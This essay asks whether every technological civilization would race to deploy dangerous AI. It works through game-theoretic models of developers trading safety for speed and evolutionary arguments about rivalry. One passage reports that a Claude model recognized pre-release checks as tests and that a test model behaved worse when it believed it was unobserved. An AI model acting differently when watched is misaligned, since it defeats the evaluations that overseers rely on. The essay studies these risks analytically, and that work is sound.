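# Would every technological civilization race to deploy dangerous AI?

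## The claim that every technological civilization would race to deploy AI

Companies and governments on Earth are competing to build artificial intelligence (AI) more capable than people, and many of those involved believe it could be dangerous. They continue partly because they expect a rival to build it first if they hold back. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, suggested that other species may face the same predicament.

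Amodei opens *The Adolescence of Technology* with a scene from the film of Carl Sagan's novel *Contact*. A panel asks an astronomer, who may represent humanity before an alien civilization, what single question she would ask the aliens. She answers, "how did you survive this technological adolescence without destroying yourself?" Near the end of the essay, Amodei imagines that "this same story plays out on thousands of worlds". In his account, a species becomes sentient, learns to use tools, gets through industrialization and nuclear weapons, and faces its last and hardest test when it learns to make machines that think.

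Amodei expects the result of the test to depend on a species' character and determination. But the obstacles the essay lists just before this passage have little to do with character: if one company holds back, others will build the same thing nearly as fast, nobody can enforce a halt, and the prize is so large that a civilization can hardly restrain itself. Amodei calls this "the trap". If incentives create the trap, a brave species might be as likely to fall into it as a timid one, and the trap would not be unique to humans.

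A technological civilization here is a society of any species that can build machines at least as intelligent as its members. The claim is that every such civilization would face a race to deploy AI, a contest in which each party gains by deploying first and can speed up by taking less care.

### Five premises

Amodei offers the thousands of worlds as something to imagine and does not argue for them. An argument would need five premises.

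1. Several builders: at least two parties in the civilization can build powerful AI at about the same time, and each decides for itself.
2. Rivalry: each party does better by getting there first, or does worse if another party gets there first.
3. Care costs time: testing an AI, and fixing what the tests turn up, delays its deployment.
4. No binding agreement: the parties cannot exchange promises of care that anyone will enforce.
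5. Generality: the four conditions above hold for most technological species.

The first four premises together imply a race, and the generality premise extends that conclusion to civilizations beyond Earth. All four are needed. A lone builder would have no one to lose to. Without rivalry, a slower builder could be pleased to see a faster one finish first. If being careful took no extra time, every builder would be careful, and if builders could enforce a promise to be careful, they would have good reason to make one.

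The four conditions seem fairly secure for humans. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 count of 72 research programs in 37 countries working on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Several were run by actors who dismissed safety concerns. The same paper holds that building such AI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely, and that regulation can sometimes stop a race to the bottom but struggles to do so beyond a sovereign state's borders. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how the race works among companies. When one announces a breakthrough, the others rush out their own releases, often cutting planned safety evaluations short. They all end up investing less in safety than they would prefer, while their relative positions barely change.

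All of this evidence comes from one species on one planet, so it supports the four conditions but doesn't show that they hold for every technological civilization. The argument is also incomplete for humans, because the four conditions create a temptation to hurry but don't determine how strong it is. If haste were almost certain to kill whoever hurried, even a bitter rival would wait. So the argument holds only if the parties believe the advantage of speed outweighs the added danger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that they might, since officials could come to tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of an AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable to them.

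### Players, payoffs and equilibria

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Suppose two bakeries on the same street must each decide whether to open on Sundays. The bakers are the players, the parties who choose. A payoff measures how much a player likes a result, counting everything the player cares about. For now, assume the bakers care only about their own profit. Opening on Sundays brings in few new customers and costs a day's wages, but a bakery that opens alone takes business from the other. The table gives weekly profits in hundreds of dollars, with the first bakery's figure first.

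| | Second bakery stays closed | Second bakery opens |
|---|---|---|
| First bakery stays closed | 10, 10 | 7, 12 |
| First bakery opens | 12, 7 | 8, 8 |

If both stay closed, each makes 10, and either could make 12 by opening alone. Once one of them has opened, the other makes 7 by staying closed and 8 by opening too, so it opens. They end up at 8 each. There they stay, because a baker who closed alone would drop to 7. Such a resting point is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. Nash equilibria can be perfectly pleasant: where everybody drives on the right, no driver gains by moving to the left, and nobody minds. The bakers' equilibrium, however, is also a coordination failure, an outcome that all parties like less than another they could have reached together. Both bakers would rather be at 10. (Their game is a prisoner's dilemma,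 where opening pays whatever the other does; in a stag hunt the result would turn on trust.)

Both bakers can end up opening on Sunday even if neither is greedy or stupid, and both may want the day off. The same table can describe AI developers deciding whether to skip safety tests, and nothing in it depends on human anatomy or history. This makes it tempting to conclude that other technological species would race too.

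But the payoffs depend on what the players want. Suppose the bakers are sisters, and each cares about the other's profit exactly as much as her own. Each sister's payoff is now the sum of the two profits, which is 20 if both stay closed, 19 if one opens, and 16 if both open. Each does better by staying closed, whatever the other does. The dilemma has disappeared even though the street, the customers and the wages are the same. So the argument can't rest on the structure of the situation alone. It also needs the premise that the players are rivals, and whether they are depends partly on what kinds of minds evolution produces.

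The length of the working week is a real case on a larger scale. In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes expected technical progress to cut it to 15 hours within a century. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, calculates that American output per hour rose about sixfold between 1930 and 2007, while the hours an American worked in a year fell by only about a fifth between 1929 and 2000. Dasdan argues that a firm that turns its gains into leisure loses ground to firms that turn theirs into output, so all of them expand, even though both firms and workers would be better off if all held back. Other explanations include workers' own preferences. Dasdan also cites research that attributes most of the difference between American and European hours to labor regulation, which suggests that enforceable rules can change such an outcome considerably.

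Dasdan lists five conditions for this kind of failure and applies them to AI, which provides a useful check on the five premises. The conditions are that there are several independent actors; each faces a choice that can harm the others; each does better by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the others do; all prefer general cooperation to general defection; and enforcement is hard. Dasdan gives a computer-checked proof that when the third and fourth conditions hold, a single round of the game has exactly one equilibrium, and it is a coordination failure. Among identical actors, this kind of equilibrium occurs only when both conditions hold.

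"Several builders" and "no binding agreement" closely match two of Dasdan's conditions. Rivalry and the cost of care are reasons why defecting might be advantageous, but, as already noted, they do not guarantee that it is. Dasdan likewise claims only that AI development has this structure when the payoffs meet certain conditions. None of the five premises separately states the preference for general cooperation. For AI, that preference comes from the danger. If hasty AI were harmless, a race to deploy it would be ordinary competition, and most people would welcome it. The generality premise has no counterpart in Dasdan, who writes about human firms and states.

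### Every civilization, most, or many

"Universal" can mean three things, and each requires very different evidence. The strongest reading is that every technological civilization races. The astronomer Michael Garrett considers a claim of similar scope in *AI may be to blame for our failure to make contact* (2024), where he asks whether superintelligence could be a bottleneck for "all civilizations", though his question is more about the machines than the race to build them. A single exception, such as a species with one careful builder, would refute the claim that every civilization races. For that claim to hold, the four conditions would have to follow from something no species can avoid, just as every living thing needs a source of energy, and it is hard to see how anyone could establish that from the example of Earth.

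A weaker reading is that most civilizations would race, which is what the generality premise needs. It is harder to satisfy than it seems, because all four conditions must hold in the same civilization. If each condition holds in 80 percent of civilizations, independently of the others, all four hold together in 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent. For all four to hold in more than half, each would have to hold in more than 84 percent. This calculation probably underestimates the share, because the conditions seem likely to occur together. For example, a species whose ancestors competed in separate groups may well have both several builders and rivalry between them. If the four conditions always occurred together, all four would hold in 80 percent of civilizations. These figures are only illustrative, but they show that a defender of "most" has to argue about how the conditions are linked as well as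 how common each one is.

The weakest version of the claim is merely that the race is common, and Amodei's picture requires no more than this. If a hundred thousand civilizations reached the point of building AI and only one in twenty raced, the race would still happen on five thousand worlds. Even this weak version, if true, would be evidence against the idea that the race comes from something peculiar to humans.

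### From a race to a disaster

None of these readings implies that racing ends in disaster. The danger is misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend and would reject, and racing is distinct from misalignment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats competition as a pressure that often works through other mechanisms, such as weaker evaluation, thinner safety margins and earlier deployment, rather than causing a catastrophe by itself. According to the paper, competition need not reduce safety at all, since legal liability and the commercial value of a reliable product can favor safety.

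Experts differ on how much weight to give that pull. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study of 272 experts, who could revise their answers after reading one another's comments. Some were hopeful that a little coordination might be enough, because developers will want to avoid an AI version of the 1979 Three Mile Island reactor accident and the backlash that would follow. Developers could perhaps coordinate through an insurance company that they own jointly and use to police one another. Another expert revised their scores after reading the comments, reasoning that quite severe harms can be traced back to cut corners and pressure to deploy.

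A developer under no pressure to race can also fail to make its AI safe. Amodei considers misalignment a real risk that a heated race makes harder to address, though he denies that it is inevitable, or even probable from first principles. Even a developer with no rivals and unlimited time would have to find reliable ways to test its AI. Anthropic found that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 could recognize some pre-release checks as tests, which makes a good result harder to trust. When researchers altered a test model so that it believed nobody was evaluating it, its behavior got worse. A reckless developer might still avoid misalignment if its methods happened to produce an AI with acceptable goals.

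How much harm a race does therefore depends on how hard alignment is. Suppose a careful builder has a 10 percent chance of ending up with misaligned AI and a hasty builder has a 40 percent chance. Racing then quadruples the risk, though a hasty builder would still probably succeed and a careful one could still fail. The race matters little if alignment is so easy that haste raises the chance of failure only from 1 percent to 2 percent, or so hard that care lowers it only from 99 percent to 95 percent. A race does the most harm between these extremes, when alignment is difficult but patient work makes success much more likely.

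If civilizations raced to deploy AI for a shared reason, their outcomes would also be correlated. Suppose a thousand civilizations each have an even chance of surviving their own AI. If local accidents decide each case, about 500 survive, and the number almost certainly falls between 450 and 550. But if a single fact about rivalry and AI decides every case, and nobody yet knows which way, there is an even chance that nearly all survive and an even chance that nearly none do. This difference matters to some arguments in decision theory. In *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?*, Wilkinson (2022) argues that people who treat their own choices as evidence of what similar agents elsewhere will choose should not be cautious about moral gambles, because good and bad luck average out over so many agents. Wilkinson allows the outcomes to depend on one another if the dependence shrinks toward zero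 as the agents lie farther apart, and finds it plausible that it does. But the logic of a race would be the same at any distance, so the dependence it creates would not shrink. Christian Tarsney likewise assumes, in *Exceeding Expectations* (2018), that the value already in the rest of the universe is independent of what an agent chooses and of how the choice turns out. With a shared cause, however, humanity's own success or failure with AI would be evidence about how other civilizations had fared.

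## When rivals deploy too early: the games and the models

A small example with numbers shows how great the danger must be before rivals can resist the temptation to hurry.

### Careful or fast

Two builders are each close to finishing a powerful AI, and each must choose to be careful or fast. If the AI works as intended, the builder that deploys first gets 10 and the other gets 2, since some of the benefits will reach it anyway. A fast builder always beats a careful one, and if both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. A careful winner's AI is safe, but a fast winner's AI causes a disaster with probability p, in which case both builders get 0.

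Two careful builders can expect 6 each, the average of 10 and 2. The other payoffs in the table shrink as p grows, because the builders collect them only if there is no disaster.

| A builder's expected payoff | Any p | p = 0.2 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Fast against a careful rival | 10(1 − p) | 8 | 5 |
| Both fast | 6(1 − p) | 4.8 | 3 |
| Careful against a fast rival | 2(1 − p) | 1.6 | 1 |

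At p = 0.2, a builder does better by being fast whatever its rival does. Speed raises its payoff from 6 to 8 against a careful rival, and from 1.6 to 4.8 against a fast one. So both go fast and get 4.8 each, though each would get 6 if both were careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the game the two bakers were playing. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised it in 1950 at RAND, an American research organization. Its name comes from a story about two suspects in separate cells, each tempted to betray the other.

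At p = 0.5, being fast is so dangerous that a builder gains from it only if its rival is fast too. Against a careful rival, a builder gets 6 by being careful and 5 by being fast. Against a fast rival, it gets 3 by being fast and 1 by being careful, because the rival may still cause a disaster and the careful builder is certain to come second. The game now has two Nash equilibria, one in which both builders are careful and one in which both are fast. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will each chase a hare if they doubt that the others will do their part.

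Against a careful rival, a builder can expect 6 by also being careful. Going fast gives 10 if all goes well, a gain of 4, and 0 if there is a disaster, a loss of 6. Going fast therefore has the higher expected value only while p, the probability of disaster, is below 4/(4 + 6) = 0.4.

In the stag hunt, a builder does better by being careful only if it thinks the probability that its rival will be careful is above 2(1 − p)/(3p). That threshold is two-thirds at p = 0.5 and one-sixth at p = 0.8. Greater danger therefore makes it easier for builders to choose care, but when p is just above 0.4, they must be almost certain of each other, and a little doubt will push both into a race that neither wants.

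They also need to agree about the danger, because one optimist is enough to start the race. If one builder puts p at 0.3 and the other puts it at 0.6, the optimist goes fast regardless. The pessimist sees this coming and goes fast too, because he expects 2.4 from going fast and only 0.8 from being careful.

### When two fast builders are worse than one

In this example a second fast builder adds no danger, because only the winner's AI matters. That could easily be wrong, since two hasty AIs might come into conflict, or two hasty builders might push each other to skip more tests. Suppose the chance of disaster is 0.2 if one builder is fast and 0.8 if both are. A builder with a careful rival still prefers to be fast, because it gets 8 instead of 6. But with a fast rival it gets 1.6 by being careful and 1.2 by being fast, so each builder prefers to do the opposite of the other.

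This is the game of chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves is the chicken. It has three equilibria. In two of them, one builder goes fast and the other lets it win, which keeps the risk at 0.2. But each builder wants the other to give way, and nothing in the game settles which of them will. In the third, both choose at random, each going fast five times in six. Disaster then strikes about 61 percent of the time, and each builder's expected payoff is only 2.3.

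If one fast builder creates a 20 percent risk, the game is chicken only if two create a risk above 73 percent, the point at which it becomes better to back down than to join in. Two independent 20 percent risks combine to just 36 percent. If the risks are independent and either AI can cause the disaster, chicken never arises in this example. The game is a prisoner's dilemma below p = 0.4 and a stag hunt from 0.4 to two-thirds. Above two-thirds, each builder does better by being careful no matter what its rival does.

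Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, finds a similar pattern in a game about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs a better AI, which designs a better one in turn. A builder who starts the process gains 1, and the process does expected damage of r to everyone. If two processes do twice the damage of one, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when r is between 1/2 and 1. Above 1, nobody starts, because a builder would lose more than it gained by starting. If a second process adds no damage, there is no prisoner's dilemma. Both builders start and are better off when r is below 1, and they are in a stag hunt when r is above 1. Conitzer suspects that the truth lies between these extremes.

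### Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), by a philosophy teacher, disputes two writers who think that nobody can stop the race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that any arms control arrangement for superintelligence would be "extremely unstable" because a party could break out of it too easily. Hunter Ash, a critic of the AI safety movement, added that AI differs from nuclear weapons. A country can build a nuclear bomb without using it, and the threat of retaliation deters countries from using theirs. But Ash argued that building a superintelligent AI already amounts to using it, so a country that held back would have nothing to retaliate with. He concluded that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%".

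The philosopher's reply is a game in which each side either builds or pauses. If both pause, both get 0. If one side wins with a safe AI, it gains W and the other loses W. If doom occurs, both lose D. Against a rival who pauses, building is a gamble between gaining W and losing D, so it stops being worthwhile once the chance of doom exceeds W/(W + D). If doom is as bad as winning is good, this threshold is 50 percent, as Ash says. If doom is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10 percent, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1 percent. Above the threshold the game is a stag hunt, and a treaty to pause would not strictly need enforcement, as long as each side could be sure that the other was complying. Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10 percent or more, which would make the game a stag hunt for anyone who thinks doom is at least nine times as bad as winning is good.

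The algebra is right, and both builders follow the same rule, with a gain of 4, a loss of 6 and a threshold of 0.4. So the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma at some levels of danger but not at others. People can also dispute how bad doom is compared with winning. One reader of *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* pointed out that winning might mean shaping the whole future by one's own values or, for a ruler who hopes AI will cure aging, living a very long life.

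The argument is less reassuring when the alternative to haste is a careful race rather than a pause. If both sides pause, nobody loses, so the fear of losing doesn't affect the philosopher's threshold. In a careful race, however, a builder may still come second. Its enmity measures how bad it finds a rival's success, from 0 (no worse than its own) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). In the two-builder example, enmity is 0.8 because first place is worth 10 and second place is worth 2. The threshold for p is half the enmity, so it rises to 0.5 at an enmity of 1 and falls to 0.1 at an enmity of 0.2. Builders who hate losing can therefore be in a prisoner's dilemma at a level of danger that would put builders who mind it less in a stag hunt.

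Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, derive a similar condition for two countries. A is the value of coming first, B is the value of coming second, x is the chance that a country which takes its time still beats one that accelerates, and c is the loss to both if either accelerates. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, and otherwise a coordination game structured like a stag hunt. For the two builders, the left side is 4, which equals the 10p a fast builder stands to lose when p is 0.4. If the careful builder had a one-in-four chance of winning anyway, the left side would fall to 2 and builders would have less reason to rush.

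The rivals in all these games are evenly matched. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) lets one state start ahead of the other. Each state either pauses or races, and racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. If the states think a catastrophe would do little harm compared with losing, both race, especially when they are neck and neck. If they think it would do much more harm, both pause. For some values in between, they face a stag hunt. But when one state has a clear lead, it may pause because it is likely to win anyway, while its rival races because racing is its only chance of winning. A treaty based on mutual trust would not help in that case, because the laggard would race even if it were sure that the leader would pause.

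In some races, both sides would rather both race than both be safe, which game theorists call a deadlock rather than a dilemma. The race game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has this structure if risk is ignored, because each player gets 2 per round when both are unsafe and 1 when both are safe. The game becomes a dilemma only when the players account for the danger that builds up over the rounds. Once unsafe players have more than about a 13 percent chance of losing everything, both would be better off playing safe throughout.

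It is also puzzling that players in a stag hunt would end up in the worse equilibrium. Conitzer illustrates how this could happen with two neighbors who like candles and share a duplex that may contain extremely flammable materials. If it does, one neighbor's candle is enough to burn the whole house down, so each might as well light candles if the other does. It seems crazy for both to light them when both could refrain, but perhaps they have always lit tiny candles, which did no harm, and the shops now sell only huge ones. Each still expects the other to carry on as before. AI developers might likewise keep racing out of habit after racing has stopped being harmless.

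### How much safety rivals give up

In the games so far, builders could only be careful or fast, but real builders can give up caution a little at a time. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much they would give up.

In their model, each of n teams has a capability between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability s, using the winning team's s, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e is its enmity. When µ is large, skill matters more than haste, because the teams' capabilities are so spread out that skipping precautions seldom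 changes who wins.

Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. This is somewhat plausible, because organizations know what resources they have but not how hard AI will be to build. Since the teams are all in the same position, we can look for an equilibrium in which they all choose the same safety level s and each wins with probability 1/n. Now suppose one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε.

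The cut helps if the team would otherwise have lost by less than ε. The chance of this is ε/µ, however many rivals there are. Winning is worth s to the team, and losing is worth s(1 − e), so a win in place of a loss is worth se. The expected gain is therefore εse/µ. The cut hurts if the team would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/n, because its AI is now more likely by ε to cause a disaster. The expected loss is ε/n. In equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal:

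se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en).

If safety were any higher than µ/(en), each team would gain by reducing its own. Teams that start out careful could fall to that level in small steps, each responding to the others' last cut. If µ is at least as large as en, no team ever gains by reducing safety, and every team chooses complete safety.

With µ = 1 and enmity e = 1, two teams settle on a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 0.5. Five teams settle on 0.2, which raises the chance of disaster to 0.8. If the technology stays the same but enmity is halved to 0.5, the risk disappears for two teams and falls to 0.6 for five.

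The formula does not apply to a lone team. With n = 1, e = 1 and µ = 0.5, it would give a 50 percent chance of disaster, which makes no sense. A team without rivals has nobody to overtake, so the ε/µ chance of turning a loss into a win does not exist. Cutting safety brings only danger, and the team chooses s = 1. (In this model complete safety is available to anyone who wants it. A real lone builder might try its best and still fail.)

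Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
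| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.67 |

In every row, the risk is higher when teams know more. A team that knows only its own capability takes fewer precautions when it is weak, because it would probably lose if it were careful. In equilibrium, its level of safety is proportional to its capability. The most capable team still wins, but if all the teams are weak, the winner will have taken few precautions.

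When every team's capability is known, the danger comes from close races. Suppose the best team has safety s and leads the runner-up by Δ in capability. The runner-up can overtake it by lowering its own safety to just under s − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If it accepts defeat, it gets s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. Overtaking is worthwhile whenever s is greater than Δ/e, so the leader must reduce its safety to Δ/e to stay ahead. With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is only 0.1, and disaster is 90 percent likely. Teams that knew no one's capability, including their own, could not tell that the race was close, and would choose the safety level that suited an average race.

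More teams usually mean more danger, but they can reduce it when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. A larger field then makes it less likely that the winner is a weak team that gambled. With µ = 4 and e = 0.5, the risk is 4.7 percent for two teams and 4.0 percent for five.

The version where teams know nothing has no stag hunt, because a team can always cut safety by an amount too small to be frightening. A builder who must choose between careful and fast has to accept the whole danger at once. Roussel and colleagues say they found a stag hunt partly because the states in their model make an all-or-nothing choice. This suggests that, for real developers, it matters whether there is a clear step that everyone can recognize as going too far. Conitzer notes that if no such step exists, people can create one by defining a red line.

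### The suicide region

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) examines when a party would deploy an AI that it expects to do it more harm than good. Let V be the value of a working AI, π the probability that it works, D the harm a disaster does to each party, and I the cost of deploying. In the simplest case, only the party that deploys first, the leader, benefits from a working AI. The leader expects a payoff of πV − (1 − π)D − I, and its rival, the follower, expects −(1 − π)D.

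The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same whether a party leads or follows, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. Leading is better whenever πV is greater than I, no matter how bad the disaster would be. If π = 0.8, D = 100 and I = 10, a party would rather lead than follow once V exceeds 12.5, but it expects a net gain from leading only once V exceeds 37.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". At V = 25, for instance, a party expects to lose 10 by leading, but deploys because it expects to lose 20 by following.

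If D rises to 1,000, the lower boundary stays at 12.5 and the upper one increases to 262.5. Tan concludes that a worse disaster does nothing to deter the parties and widens the range in which they deploy at an expected loss. Nuclear deterrence works differently, because a country that refrains from striking stays safe as long as its enemy also refrains. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) shows that if the winner takes everything, the suicide region exists whenever the expected damage is above zero.

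Both calculations compare leading with following and leave out the possibility that nobody deploys, in which case both parties get 0, which beats losing 10. Tan acknowledges assuming that the race is already underway and that a party takes its rival's acceleration as given. Suppose instead that the rival also chooses whether to rush, and that if both rush, each has an even chance of leading. At V = 25, each then expects to lose 15 if both rush. Each party does better to match its rival, whether the rival waits or rushes, so the game is a stag hunt, as it is throughout the suicide region.

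With D = 100, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when V is between 37.5 and 62.5, and above 62.5 both parties would rather race than wait forever. If V is 50, raising D from 100 to 1,000 turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. The worse disaster helps because it makes mutual waiting stable, but not if the parties are convinced that their rivals will deploy.

According to Tan, such parties are even more eager to deploy if they believe their own AI is safer than their rival's. If a party thinks its own AI would work with probability 0.8 and its rival's with only 0.7, then at V = 25 it still expects to lose 10 by leading, but it now expects to lose 30 by following. The worse the disaster, the more the difference in safety matters, so the party that worries most about AI can have the strongest reason to deploy first. If each party believes its own AI is safer, both will rush to deploy first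 to reduce the risk of disaster.

Sharing the prize has the opposite effect, because a party that loses little by coming second has less reason to rush. If the follower received 40 percent of the value of a working AI, the lower boundary would rise from 12.5 to 62.5 and the suicide region would disappear.

### When rivals can see each other slow down

A party that can watch what its rival does doesn't have to assume the rival will rush. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he would probably support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses these remarks to introduce a model of two firms that keep improving a technology until they decide to stop for good. The further the leading firm goes, the greater the risk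 of a disaster that ends both firms' profits.

When the risk is low, each firm continues regardless of what its rival does, but when the risk is high, each prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops. If each firm can immediately see when the other stops, the race has a definite end. Beyond a certain level of technology, a firm running alone would stop because further profit would no longer justify the danger. Its rival can therefore stop first, confident that the other will follow. If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain.

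Trust also matters, because if each firm thinks it too likely that its rival is the kind that never stops, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Faster news about whether a rival has stopped does not always help, since each firm would like to wait for proof before stopping itself. The kind of information rivals can get about each other matters as well as the amount. Seeing each other stop still helps the firms on the whole, whereas seeing each other's capabilities harms the teams in the model of Armstrong and colleagues.

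The firms in *Racing to Ruin* can only stop, and they can never start again. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets each firm vary its speed between 0, a pause, and 1, an all-out race. Safety research advances at a constant speed g, which is less than 1. A disaster can happen at any moment while the leading firm's AI is ahead of safety research, but not otherwise, and the risk may grow as the gap widens. A firm's profits grow at a rate of α for each unit of its own capability and shrink at a rate of β for each unit of its rival's, where α is larger than β.

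The results depend on how dangerous racing is, which the model expresses as a single average hazard. If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and the firms cannot keep pace with safety forever. If it is above (1 − g)α, both firms can keep pace with safety, and racing is not an equilibrium. Between the two cutoffs, racing and keeping pace with safety are both equilibria.

A racing firm advances faster than safety research by 1 − g. If both firms race, each gains from its own extra capability and suffers from its rival's, for a net benefit of (1 − g)(α − β). Both are better off racing when the danger is smaller than that. But a firm whose rival will race regardless gives up (1 − g)α by slowing down, so it is better off slowing down alone only if the danger exceeds that larger amount. These two amounts are the cutoffs, and they differ by (1 − g)β. Between them, the outcome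 depends on trust. This range would disappear if neither firm's progress hurt the other (β = 0).

In one of their examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 1/2, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. The hazard is 0.9, which falls between them. If the firms start level with each other and with safety research, each gets 0.40 when both pace and 0.34 when both race, measured against its initial profits. But a firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing does worse than if it had raced too. This is again a stag hunt, now between firms that can change their minds at any time.

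When racing is the only equilibrium in this model, both firms prefer it to pacing, so they are not in a prisoner's dilemma. (The rest of society may not prefer it, because the firms count only their own profits.) A prisoner's dilemma requires a chance to get ahead while the rival is still being careful, and a firm has no such chance if its rival notices immediately and speeds up too. That chance returns when Fudenberg and Koh let firms hide a new AI until they deploy it. The longer a firm can hide its progress, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival reacts. If the hazard is in the middle range and never rises above the upper cutoff, pacing is possible only when this delay is short enough. Even if nothing enforces the rivals' promises, then, their ability to hide what they are building can affect whether pacing is possible.

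The pacing equilibrium also specifies what two tied firms do at each distance from safety. If their AI is behind safety research, they race until it draws level, then slow to the pace of safety research. If their AI is a little ahead, they both pause until safety research catches up. But if it is far ahead, they race, even though both would have been glad to keep pace earlier. The AI they have already built would stay dangerous during a pause, and they would give up a great deal of growth in a long one. A civilization that intends to stop its race may therefore find it much harder to do so late.

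Faster safety research and more patient firms both make pacing easier to sustain. But in this model, safety improves at the same speed whatever the firms do. If racing firms drew researchers away from safety, the gap would widen faster than it does in the model.

### What the mathematics leaves to be settled

Like the bakers' table, these calculations apply to players of any species. If two players are in the same position and each has two options, each player has four possible payoffs, which can be ranked in 24 ways. Swapping the names of the options turns each ranking into another that describes the same game, so there are only 12 different games. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) gives the same number in its classification of AI risks.

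But which game two builders play depends on their payoffs, which game theory does not supply. Technology may determine some of them. The chance that a hastily built AI fails, the time a builder saves by skipping precautions and the possible speed of safety research may all depend on general facts about building minds, so they might be much the same everywhere. The number of builders, their patience and their hostility to each other depend on the species and its history. So does what they count as a disaster, since some creatures might not mind being replaced by their machines.

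Suppose two civilizations have identical technology, and in both, a fast builder's AI has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster. In the first, builders have an enmity of 0.8, like the two builders above, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma and both go fast. In the second, the enmity is 0.4, which lowers the threshold to 0.2, so the builders are in a stag hunt, and both will be careful if they trust each other.

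## Why evolution elsewhere should produce both rivals and cooperators

How hostile another species' AI builders would be to one another depends on how their minds came about, and there is good reason to think natural selection would help shape minds on any planet.

### Natural selection on any planet

Natural selection occurs wherever offspring resemble their parents (heredity), individuals differ (variation), and some of the differences affect how many offspring they leave (differential success). It doesn't depend on a particular mechanism of heredity, and Darwin described it without knowing about genes. Suppose one individual in a thousand has a heritable trait that gives it 10 percent more offspring than the others. After 100 generations, about 93 percent of the population has the trait. The result is the same whatever the organisms are made of and wherever they live.

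Very simple things might escape natural selection. A molecule that copied itself perfectly would never vary, so it could not improve, and one that made too many errors would soon fall apart. Neither could become complex. An eye has many parts that work together, and chance alone is very unlikely to assemble them, but selection can do it by keeping one small improvement after another. So a creature complex enough to build machines must have evolved by natural selection, or been designed by something that did.

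The Cambridge zoologist Arik Kershenbaum bases his account of alien life on this argument in *The Zoologist's Guide to the Galaxy* (2020). He admitted in Nautilus' *Life Beyond Human Has to Play by the Rules* (2021) that relying on natural selection because nobody can think of an alternative is uncomfortable. But he added that the three conditions are so general that life on most planets would evolve by natural selection even if another mechanism existed.

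Some results of evolution also seem likely to recur. Flight evolved four times on Earth, in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, and always with wings, because physics allows few other ways to fly. Kershenbaum thinks that mathematics limits social life in a similar way, and calls game theory "applicable on any planet". This inference is less secure than the one about wings, because much of the cooperation on Earth depends on how relatives share genes. Kershenbaum conceded in Quanta Magazine's *Why Extraterrestrial Life May Not Seem Entirely Alien* (2021) that we don't know what aliens have for genes, so their social lives may be completely different.

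### From selection to rivalry

A trait spreads when its bearers leave more offspring than others do, so selection favors relative success. In a population of a thousand, an individual that slightly reduces one neighbor's offspring helps the other 998 as much as itself. It would increase its own share of the next generation about a thousand times as much by having that many more offspring itself. The two methods work equally well only in a population of two. In a large population, selection should therefore mostly produce creatures that pursue their own gain and care little about a stranger's loss, rather than creatures that enjoy hurting each other.

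But pursuing their own gain is enough to make them rivals when they want the same thing. The two AI builders became rivals without any ill will because most of the prize went to the winner.

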